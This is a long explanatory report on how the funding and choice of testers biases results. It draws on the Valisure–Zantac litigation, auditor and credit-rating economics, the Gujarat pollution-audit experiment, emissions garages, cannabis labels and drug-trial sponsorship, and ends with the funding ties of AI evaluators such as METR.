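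Reinhart quashed the subpoenas on 28 January (Bolado, 2022, *Drugmakers Won't Get Discovery From Valisure In Zantac MDL*). *Judge denies Zantac Drugmakers Valisure Discovery*, by Matthews & Associates, a firm that represents plaintiffs, quotes his reasons. He reasoned that the evidence had "limited, if any, importance" once the plaintiffs had disclaimed Valisure, and that the drug makers already had enough for a circumstantial case that Valisure had campaigned to sway the FDA and the public.

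A laboratory's findings can start a lawsuit, but if the plaintiffs then hire different experts, the defendants may never see the first laboratory's contracts. Forcing every laboratory to open its files, however, would be expensive for the laboratories. Valisure told Bloomberg that it had spent about $500,000 on legal fees in the Zantac case, most of a year's revenue. When it asked the drug makers to pay, it argued that such costs would let companies discourage investigations of their products (Bolado, *Valisure Wants Fees For Quashed Subpoena In Zantac MDL*, 2022). Reinhart refused because the companies had been justified in seeking the documents (Curley, *Valisure Can't Get Fees For Quashed Subpoena In Zantac MDL*, 2022). A short mandatory disclosure of who paid for a published test, and who saw it early, would have answered many of GSK's questions for far less money.

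### The FDA's inspection and letter

FDA inspectors arrived at Valisure on 26 May 2021, two days after the laboratory published its sunscreen findings. Bloomberg presents the visit as an attack on a laboratory that had embarrassed the agency. Bloomberg adds that about two-thirds of the FDA's funding for drug work comes from drug company fees, which gives the agency its own conflict of interest.

In its memo ordering the inspection, the FDA (2021) also gave as a reason that Valisure's website now offered to test drugs for manufacturers. Laboratories that help manufacturers decide whether to release a batch must follow the FDA's Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) rules. The memo refers to a copy of the website from 22 February, so staff were apparently looking into Valisure three months before the sunscreen announcement. The FDA also had earlier disputes in mind and told inspectors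 to find out how Valisure had tested metformin for NDMA and to collect its certificates for ranitidine.

The FDA sent Valisure its conclusions on 5 December 2022, about 17 months after the inspection ended, in an "untitled letter", which is milder than a formal warning letter. The FDA said that Valisure's former pharmacy had not properly investigated or reported suspect drugs. It also criticized the laboratory. Valisure had used the FDA's method for finding two impurities in valsartan to test for other impurities without validating it for them, according to Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA chides Valisure for DSCSA, analytical testing issues*. The FDA also found that analysts logged in to laboratory computers through shared administrator accounts, from which they could delete data, and that Valisure could not show that supervisors reviewed the results.

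Valisure's handling of failed tests is especially relevant to tester shopping, which includes repeating a test until it gives the wanted answer. If a drug failed the GC/MS test for nitrosamines such as NDMA, Valisure tested it again by liquid chromatography. If it passed the second time, the laboratory threw out the first result without investigating. In another case, a sample failed a test for lead, and staff changed the way they prepared it and ran it again. The second nitrosamine method may well have been the better one, because heat can cause ranitidine to form NDMA, but retesting only failures makes passes more likely. Valisure's critics usually accuse it of the opposite bias. This one would have helped the pharmacies and manufacturers that wanted their drugs cleared.

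In Valisure's *Response to Form 483* (2021), the company's reply to the inspectors, Light argued that the FDA had misunderstood the business. He said Valisure ran broad screens to give buyers extra information, and customers didn't use them to show that a drug met FDA specifications, as its contracts and certificates stated. He promised to make the disclaimers clearer and to cancel the laboratory's voluntary FDA registration. After the letter, he told Endpoints News that the inspectors had produced no evidence of manufacturing tests (*Valisure in the hot seat*, 2022).

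Light has a decent legal case, since the FDA did not conclude that Valisure had broken CGMP and had told the company in 2018 that its testing did not fall under those rules. His scientific case is less convincing, because a screen that may trigger a national recall also needs calibration and secure data. Light relied on the laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and the FDA replied that Valisure appeared to "deviate significantly" from that standard as well. Valisure had renewed its accreditation in May 2021, the month the inspectors arrived, so either the FDA was too harsh or the accreditation body had missed or tolerated significant deviations.

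### How American judges screen expert evidence

In an American trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a scientist's testimony. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Many courts had previously asked only whether a method was generally accepted in its field. Under *Daubert*, a judge also considers whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, and the standards that govern its use.

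Rule 702 requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury and that the testimony rest on sufficient facts or data. The expert must also use reliable principles and methods and apply them reliably to the case. An amendment effective 1 December 2023 states explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets all these requirements. The drafters wanted to correct judges who had left it to the jury to decide whether the data were sufficient and the methods properly applied, and they did not consider the standard new.

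This is largely a test of method. An expert who has earned millions from one side can still testify, and the other side can ask about the money in cross-examination. Judge Alex Kozinski came closer to testing for organisational independence when *Daubert* returned to a lower court in 1995. He asked whether the experts had based their opinions on research they were already doing or developed them for the lawsuit. If they had done the work for the lawsuit, he wanted other signs of reliability, such as peer review.

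### Zantac in federal and state courts

On 6 December 2022, the day after the FDA's letter, Judge Robin Rosenberg excluded the plaintiffs' scientific experts in the federal Zantac litigation and ruled for the brand-name manufacturers. *Heartburn for Valisure*, by Nelson Mullins, a law firm that defends companies, lists the faults she found: poor records of how the scientists ran their experiments, unsupported "analytical leaps", a lack of statistically significant data, and inconsistent standards for weighing studies. Nelson Mullins says she dismissed about 2,450 lawsuits, while Legal Newsline has reported both 50,000 and 75,000. The larger numbers probably include people who had registered claims but not filed suits.

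The plaintiffs' case failed because their experts could not satisfy Rule 702. Rosenberg also criticised Valisure's tests, including the heat and the unrealistic amounts of nitrite used, but the plaintiffs had already stopped relying on the company. Defence lawyers and Legal Newsline still often present the ruling as a verdict on Valisure.

The plaintiffs' main laboratory evidence came from Emery Pharma, the company that had recognised the oven problem early. According to defendants' filings reported in Legal Newsline's *Money well spent*, plaintiffs' lawyers paid Emery about $2.2 million. One of Emery's tests simulated storage in an overheated car. GSK pointed out that Emery had found much less NDMA in ranitidine before the lawyers hired it.

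That before-and-after comparison is among the more telling evidence in the Zantac records, because the client changed while the chemists and the drug stayed the same. It is not conclusive, because Emery also changed the conditions it tested, and heat does make ranitidine form more NDMA. The payments are a good reason to want an unpaid laboratory to repeat Emery's later work, but they don't weaken its earlier criticism of Valisure's oven, which went against the plaintiffs' interest.

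State courts don't have to follow federal rulings on evidence. In March 2023, Judge Evelio Grillo applied California's own test and let the plaintiffs' experts testify in a bladder cancer case, which GSK settled before trial. In Delaware, where more than 70,000 claims were pending, Judge Vivian Medinilla also admitted the experts, around the start of June 2024. She called the dispute over Emery's methods "appropriate grist for the jury's mill".

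Her ruling led trial lawyers to spend far more on Zantac advertising. They spent $3,000 in May 2024 and $1.8 million over June and July, according to figures from the research firm X Ante cited by Legal Newsline. In October, GSK agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state cases, an average of at most $27,500 each, without admitting liability. A Chicago jury had sided with GSK and another maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, in May, in the first Zantac trial to reach a verdict.

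The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Medinilla in July 2025, in *In re Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation*. It held that Delaware's rule follows the federal one, that there is no presumption in favour of admitting an expert, and that the trial judge must decide whether the evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The justices sent the case back for her to apply that standard. By then most of GSK's settlement was in place. Plaintiffs in the federal litigation have appealed Rosenberg's ruling to the Eleventh Circuit.

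Rosenberg's reasoning fits the laboratory evidence better, since neither the human trial nor the realistic stomach tests supported the plaintiffs' larger claims. The $2.2 billion is poor evidence about the chemistry, because a company facing tens of thousands of claims will also consider the cost of trials and the chance of one enormous verdict.

### The whistleblower suit against GSK

Valisure also sued GSK under the False Claims Act in 2019, according to HBW Insight's *Valisure Puts FDA Under Microscope In Complaint On Ranitidine Tests*. It alleged that GSK had concealed the cancer risk, causing government health programmes to pay for a drug they would otherwise have refused. Such complaints stay secret while the government decides whether to take over the case. In March 2024 the federal government and the states declined, and the court unsealed the complaint.

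Legal Newsline suggests that the governments may have lacked faith in the case. That is possible, but the Justice Department declines most whistleblower suits, so its refusal doesn't reveal much. GSK first announced a settlement of $70 million, and court papers in April 2025 put it at $67.5 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Millions on the way to lab that created controversial Zantac scare* (2025). When the government stays out, the whistleblower receives between 25% and 30% of the recovery. State laws set the shares of state money, but if the same rates apply, the sums are:

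| Part of the settlement | Amount | At 25% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | $61.9 million | $15.5 million | $18.6 million |
| States | $5.6 million | $1.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Total | $67.5 million | $16.9 million | $20.3 million |

Valisure would therefore gain between 24 and 29 times its 2020 revenue, before any share for its lawyers. The governments would keep at least $47 million from a case they had declined to pursue.

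From 2019, Valisure had a large financial interest in whether people believed that ranitidine was dangerous, but the public could not know about it. In January 2022, while the whistleblower suit was still under seal, Egan told Reinhart, "We don't get any money from the outcome of this case." This was true of the case before the judge, and the seal restricted what Valisure could disclose. But GSK was asking about this kind of motive and could not find the best evidence for it.

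Legal ethics rules bar lawyers from paying an expert witness a share of the winnings, because a witness with such a stake may slant the testimony. Valisure was not a witness in the wider Zantac litigation, so it could lawfully stand to gain from a parallel suit over the same allegations. Legal Newsline's *Huge payday for lab behind Zantac cancer lawsuits* (2024) reports that Valisure's lawyers in that suit were Wisner Baum, a firm that also had a leading role in the wider litigation. Valisure says its case concerned GSK's conduct and didn't depend on rulings about its laboratory methods. That argument has some merit, since the FDA confirmed that ranitidine forms NDMA in storage and a maker might have known about it. GSK denied the allegations and settled, so no court decided whether they were true.

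### Talc, pacemakers and fluorine

In litigation over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, both sides paid laboratories, and the laboratories disagreed. William Longo, who tests for plaintiffs, reported asbestos in most of the old baby-powder bottles he examined. Johnson & Johnson's experts replied that he had mistaken other mineral fragments for asbestos. In 2020 the judge overseeing the federal cases admitted Longo's electron-microscope findings but excluded other parts of his work, including his opinions about users' exposure.

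In October 2019 a laboratory working for the FDA found a trace of asbestos in one bottle of Johnson & Johnson's baby powder, and the company recalled the lot. It then hired laboratories that reported no asbestos in the same bottle, and it blamed some stray positive readings on a contaminated air conditioner in a testing room. Asbestos fibres are unevenly scattered and hard to classify under a microscope, which leaves testers plenty of room for judgement. Blind samples would help, because an analyst who doesn't know which side supplied a bottle can't favour that side.

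In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, and reported them to the short seller Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. MedSec's pay depended partly on how far St. Jude's shares fell. Muddy Waters published the findings in August, the shares dropped, and St. Jude sued both firms for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan argued that one reported crash looked like the normal behaviour of a device that was not properly connected.

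Even so, the main warning was correct. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that hackers could exploit the devices' home transmitter, and that August it announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The case supports the argument that people who profit from bad news find real defects, but it also shows the downside for patients, who learned of the weakness months before a fix existed. Security testers normally tell the manufacturer first, but doing so here would have reduced the surprise on which MedSec and Muddy Waters were betting.

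Many lawsuits over PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, rely on a cheap test for organic fluorine. All PFAS contain fluorine, but so do some other compounds, and the test cannot identify which compound is present. Federal judges have dismissed several consumer cases, including *Onaka v. Shiseido* over cosmetics and *Lowe v. Edgewell* over tampons, because the plaintiffs did not connect their test results closely enough to PFAS in the products they had bought. A plaintiff could usually fix this problem by paying for a more specific test on the product at issue.

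### When a tester must pay for being wrong

American law gives published test results strong protection. In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the non-profit Consumers Union, wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander about the room. Bose sued, and a trial judge found the description false because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court still ruled for Consumers Union in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), because Bose had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that Consumers Union knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

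In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai "Not Acceptable" because it tipped in a steering test. Suzuki produced evidence that the car had done well at first, and that staff had then changed the course and kept driving until it tipped. It also argued that the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, needed money and publicity at the time. In 2002 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find from this evidence that Consumers Union had deliberately sought a predetermined result. Consumers Union replied that it had changed the course to reproduce a real accident reported by an owner. The two sides settled in 2004, without any payment and before a jury could decide the dispute.

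These decisions leave room for honest mistakes, which is sensible because few small laboratories would publish if one faulty reading could bankrupt them. They also make the tester's records important. If a drug maker sued Valisure over the 3,000,000 figure, it would cite the early warnings about heat, and Valisure would cite the page of the petition that disclosed the problem. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that nobody had sued Valisure.

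### The limits of case records

Litigation is good at uncovering payments, emails and dates, because a judge can order people to disclose them. Without it, outsiders would know little about Emery's fees, Sipple's letter or the relationships Egan acknowledged. Litigation is much worse at showing how often a tester's interests distort its results. Nobody has counted how many laboratories work for litigants, how many tests they run, or how many of their findings hold up when someone repeats them. When a laboratory tests a shampoo for a plaintiffs' firm and finds nothing, no petition or lawsuit follows, so the test never enters the record.

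The records also over-represent bias toward alarming results. An alarming result costs a manufacturer money, and the manufacturer can afford to investigate the laboratory. A lenient report for a manufacturer usually goes into a file, and the customers it fails to protect may never learn about the test. Valisure's critics have therefore documented the influence of plaintiffs' money far more thoroughly than anyone has documented the influence of the companies that pay for most commercial testing.

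## Models, field experiments and statistics on who pays the tester

A lawsuit can show who paid a laboratory, but not what the laboratory would have reported for a different client. To estimate that, economists have modelled how testers and clients behave, and have looked for settings where many testers do the same job under different payment arrangements. They have mostly studied accountants, credit-rating agencies and garages rather than chemical laboratories. The best experiment took place among textile mills in western India.

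### Why a paid auditor might stay honest

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) is an influential account of why an auditor might tell the truth about a client that pays it. A new auditor has to learn the client's books, and switching is a nuisance for the client too, so the current auditor can charge somewhat more than it needs to keep the job worthwhile. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage over the auditor.

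But the auditor also earns quasi-rents from its other clients, and it could lose all of them if it is caught falsifying a report. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients, one of them demands a false report, refusal loses that client for certain, and exposure loses every client. An honest auditor keeps *n* − 1 clients. A dishonest one keeps all *n* with probability 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance of exposure. Cheating pays only if (1 − *d*)*n* is greater than *n* − 1, or equivalently if *d* is below 1/*n*. An auditor with four clients will therefore cheat if the chance of exposure is under 25%, while for one with 100 clients the chance has to be under 1%. On this reasoning, large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

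The argument assumes that no single client matters much more than the rest. That may be true of a firm as a whole, but not of a partner whose career depends on one account. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had an enormous amount of business to lose when it approved Enron's accounts, and it lost nearly all of it after the scandal.

It also assumes that clients will abandon an auditor with a reputation for leniency. A company that needs investors' money has some reason to hire a strict auditor, because investors want accurate accounts. But a factory that only needs a regulator to leave it alone may prefer a lenient one. In that market, a reputation for leniency would attract customers, and a bigger firm could sell lenient reports to more of them.

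### Shopping among honest testers

Published ratings can be biased even if every tester is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Skreta and Veldkamp, models an issuer who can obtain several ratings of a financial asset, publish only the most favourable and then auction the asset. Each agency's estimate is right on average. The agencies largely agree about a simple asset, so shopping gains the issuer little, but their estimates of a complicated asset vary more, and the most favourable may be far above the true value.

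Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but inflated ratings became a serious problem only in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute this to assets becoming more complicated. It was no secret that issuers could shop around for ratings. They quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, who said that a bank unhappy with one agency could "try its luck with a competitor".

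A simple case shows the size of the bias. Suppose a client orders three tests of the same product, and each result equals the true value plus an independent random error drawn from the same bell curve, centered on zero. The average of the three results is unbiased, but the highest exceeds the true value by an average of 3/(2√π) standard deviations, or about 0.85. If cannabis flower contains 20% THC, its main intoxicating compound, and each test has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a grower who publishes the best of three results will report 21.7% on average. The published figure will be above the true value seven times out of eight.

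The inflation grows with the number of tests, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the tests share errors. If half the error variance is common to all three tests, for instance because they use the same faulty reference material, the inflation falls to 0.60 standard deviations, although the shared error remains in every result. A client who wants an alarming result can produce the same bias in the other direction by choosing the worst of three. An AI developer can inflate a score by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result.

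A reader who knew that the client had ordered three tests could subtract 0.85 standard deviations to get an unbiased estimate. Readers usually don't know how many tests the client ordered, so it matters a lot whether testers disclose every result.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled both shopping by issuers and dishonesty by agencies, which may understate risk to win business. In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value and when the agencies would lose less from a damaged reputation. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro therefore expect more inflation in booms. They also find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, because issuers can shop between the two. Skreta and Veldkamp likewise conclude that more competition makes shopping worse.

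Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating, and that every rating an agency produces be made public. Both rules are needed because upfront payment removes the agency's reward for a high rating on that job, but without the disclosure rule an issuer could still pay three agencies and hide two of the ratings. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the agencies required upfront payment.

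Investors could instead commission the ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp find that this reduces the bias but could make the market for information collapse. Information is hard to sell to its users because each would rather wait for someone else to buy it. Any scheme in which patients or shoppers pay for laboratory tests has the same problem.

Studies of real ratings fit these models fairly well. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from one agency that issuers pay and another that investors pay. They found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the bond market. Neither pair could assign payment or competition at random, so other differences between the agencies or the periods may explain part of their results.

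### How much a positive result proves

A test's false-positive rate is the share of clean products that it flags. People often confuse this with the chance that a flagged product is clean, which can be very different.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 products, 10% are contaminated, and a test catches 90% of those. The table compares a careful version of the test with a sloppy one.

| | 5% false-positive rate | 30% false-positive rate |
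|---|---|---|
| Contaminated products flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean products flagged | 45 | 270 |
| All products flagged | 135 | 360 |
| Chance that a flagged product is contaminated | 67% | 25% |

Both versions find the same 90 bad products. But with the sloppy version, three out of four alarms are false.

Tester shopping can make the first test perform much like the second. If a client runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate seven times on each product and reports any positive, about 30% of clean products will be flagged, even though every laboratory involved could truthfully describe its test as 95% reliable on clean products. The repeats also catch nearly every contaminated product, so a flagged product has a 27% chance of being contaminated.

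The starting rate of contamination matters just as much. A tester who makes money from alarms has a reason to look where defects are likely, and may be good at it. If half the products it selects are contaminated, a positive result has a 75% chance of being right even with the sloppy test, and a 95% chance with the careful one. A tester's financial motive therefore isn't enough reason to discount an alarm. You also need to know how the tester chose the products and how often its method flags clean ones.

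A second test can remove much of the doubt if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. A product that the sloppy test has flagged has a 25% chance of being contaminated. If the careful test also flags it, the chance rises to 86%. A second run of Valisure's oven test would have shared the first run's error.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant hired and paid its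 own auditor.

The system already had safeguards that reformers often recommend. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and made plants change auditors after three years. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work actually cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

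The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
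- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, so they could combine different pollutants. They averaged the scores for water and for air. Because the differences kept their signs, a reading that was too high for one pollutant could offset a reading that was too low for another. A future scheme might do better to penalise errors in either direction.

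Near the end of the second year, the same colleges back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the readings to the regulator. In these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. The worst figures were for particulates, fine airborne matter that harms the lungs. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell.

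Plants could have caused some of the gap themselves. They knew when the auditor would visit, so a manager could switch on the filters for the day, but the back-checks were unannounced. However, a plant would need remarkable control over its boiler to keep emissions just under the limit so often. The gap was also much smaller in the reformed system, where plants still knew their audit dates.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting of pollution levels. Some false reporting remained. For particulates in the reformed system, 39% of audit readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

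Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when it worked under the new rules. The auditors clearly knew how to measure pollution, and the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey took 2,953 pollution samples from 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The estimated change in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, was 203 mg per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further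 treatment, and the legal limit was 30 mg per litre. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 60 mg per litre.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which moved closer to the limit without getting under it. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the old system also influence the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

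### Why nobody can say which reform worked

Every plant in the reformed system got all four measures, so the comparison with the old system measures only their combined effect. It can't show the effect of random assignment without back-checks, or of back-checks when plants still choose their auditors. Testing every combination of the four measures would have split the 473 plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few for useful estimates.

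Duflo and colleagues also expected the measures to depend on one another. If the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone occasionally checks the work. A flat fee without checks lets an auditor keep the money and skip the measurements, or take a bribe as well. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the laboratory work.

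The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some evidence about that part of the reform. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Attributing the rise to the bonus assumes that nothing else changed for only one of the groups at the start of that year. The researchers could not measure the change in accuracy directly because they had no back-checks of the old system from earlier seasons, but the higher readings were probably more accurate, given how much auditors had been under-reporting.

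The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, even though its readings didn't affect their pay. They may have realised that someone might look at the rest of their work.

The Gujarat result is still the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays a tester, along with checks on its work, can change what the tester reports. How far the result applies to other fields is less certain. In Gujarat, the auditors followed a standard procedure for measuring known pollutants, and dozens of audit firms were available. The regulator also had real power over the plants, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the study. AI evaluators have no such settled procedure, which would make random assignment harder to apply.

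### Garages and car owners in New York

The owner of a polluting car also wants a lenient tester, and in New York State there is often another garage nearby. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 licensed facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't undercut each other, but they could attract customers by passing their cars. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than a test fee.

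Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only about 7% of tests ended in failure, so each additional competitor eliminated roughly one in every 80 failures. The first competitor seems to matter about three times as much as the average one. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no facility had had a competitor within 0.2 miles.

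Bennett and colleagues tested other possible explanations for higher pass rates, such as that cars in crowded districts are better maintained or that mechanics with close neighbours learn more tricks from one another. They looked at cases where competition should make no difference. Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of nearby competitors, and neither did pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

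The state's rules also made cheating easier on older cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that take a good deal of driving to set again. The state allowed two unset indicators in cars from 2000 or earlier and only one in newer cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better maintenance in competitive areas could explain this without cheating only if the difference in maintenance stopped abruptly at the 2001 model year.

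Bennett and colleagues caution that their results are not definitively causal, because garages choose where to open. They also infer cheating from patterns in the data rather than observing it. But their checks are good, and the result agrees with the models in which more testers give customers more chances to shop around. The result also shows the limits of light policing. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for every facility, and revoked 66 licences.

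### Cannabis potency

Cannabis testing is closer to the laboratory work in the earlier cases, because chemists do the testing and the result goes on a label. Shoppers pay more for high-THC flower, and growers generally choose and pay the laboratory. Jikomes and Zoorob (2018, *Scientific Reports*) examined Washington State's test records and found that some licensed laboratories reported systematically higher potency than others. The differences remained after they adjusted for other likely explanations.

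Zoorob (2021) examined THC test results from Washington and Nevada in the *Journal of Cannabis Research*. In both states the number of products jumped just above 20% THC, a round figure that appeals to buyers, and natural variation between plants would not explain the jump. The laboratories may have inflated results slightly to reach 20%, but growers could also have produced the jump by retesting batches that fell a little short, even if the laboratories reported every measurement honestly.

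Other researchers have bought cannabis in shops and measured its THC again. Schwabe and colleagues (2023), in *Uncomfortably high*, tested 23 samples of flower from ten Colorado dispensaries. About 70% had THC levels more than 15% below the label, though this is a rough figure because the sample was small. A larger study from the University of Colorado Boulder, *Accuracy of labeled THC potency across flower and concentrate cannabis products* (2025), covered 277 products from 52 dispensaries. Labels were within 15% of the researchers' own measurement for 96% of concentrates but only about 57% of flower. On average, the flower contained less THC than its label claimed.

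The good result for concentrates makes it harder to blame the laboratories for high THC labels on flower. A laboratory willing to add a few points to a flower result could do the same for an extract, although buyers may care less about an extract's exact number. Extracts are also much more uniform than plants. One bud can be stronger than another from the same crop, and THC breaks down in storage. Random variation between buds would make some labels too low and others too high, so it doesn't explain why flower labels are too high on average. Ageing might, and so might growers sending laboratories their best buds. To separate these explanations, a regulator would need to take its own random samples, split each one, and send the halves to different laboratories at the same time without revealing the grower.

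### Drug trials and their sponsors

The largest body of evidence on payment and results comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions (19% to 51%). If half of the independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be expected to. The few papers on harms were inconclusive.

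Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or kept track of them. The sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The bias may also enter through choices that the usual checks of study quality miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or not publishing a disappointing trial.

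Part of the 27% could also have an innocent explanation, if companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work while public funders take on harder questions. In 2006, Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored studies, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same pairs of drugs, sponsored by different companies, reached opposite conclusions. The innocent explanation can't account for these findings, because two drugs can't each be better than the other.

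### Testers paid to find faults

Nearly all this research concerns payers who want good news. No one has run an experiment like the Gujarat one on whistleblowers, short sellers or plaintiffs' laboratories. The models apply whichever result the client wants, so the same biases should appear in reverse when the client wants bad news, but their size is unknown.

The closest experiment comes from psychiatry. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, especially on a scale that leaves more to the expert's judgement. This is good evidence that a client who wants an alarming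 answer is more likely to get one, though scoring a personality takes more judgement than measuring benzene.

New York's garages also had a reason to fail cars, since a failure can lead to repair work. Bennett and colleagues think this mattered much less than the wish to keep customers. A car that still fails after $450 of repairs can get a one-year exemption. An owner who doubts a failure can take the car to another garage or complain to the state, but hardly any owners seek a second opinion on a pass. Drug makers also have more reason to retest after a failure than after a pass, so wrong failures may be discovered sooner than wrong passes even if testers produce both equally often.

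Murrie's design would suit chemistry well. A researcher could send identical coded samples to a group of laboratories, tell half that the client was the manufacturer and half that it was a law firm suing the manufacturer, and compare the results.

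## Funding, staff and ownership ties of AI evaluators

Nobody has run an experiment like that on AI evaluators, so outsiders rely on donor lists, investment announcements, staff biographies and the disclosures that evaluators attach to their reports.

Interest in these ties grew in September 2026, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. Only a few small groups do this work. Most are nonprofits, and nobody has settled how to fund them, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

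### METR's donors and its free computing

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its named supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI.

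METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also declines donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Without that rule, an employee with a large shareholding in a developer could help fund its assessor.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* annualises this to $142 million in commitments. That figure is misleading, because donors can pledge money over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months. Still, METR could probably keep paying its staff if it lost the goodwill of any one company.

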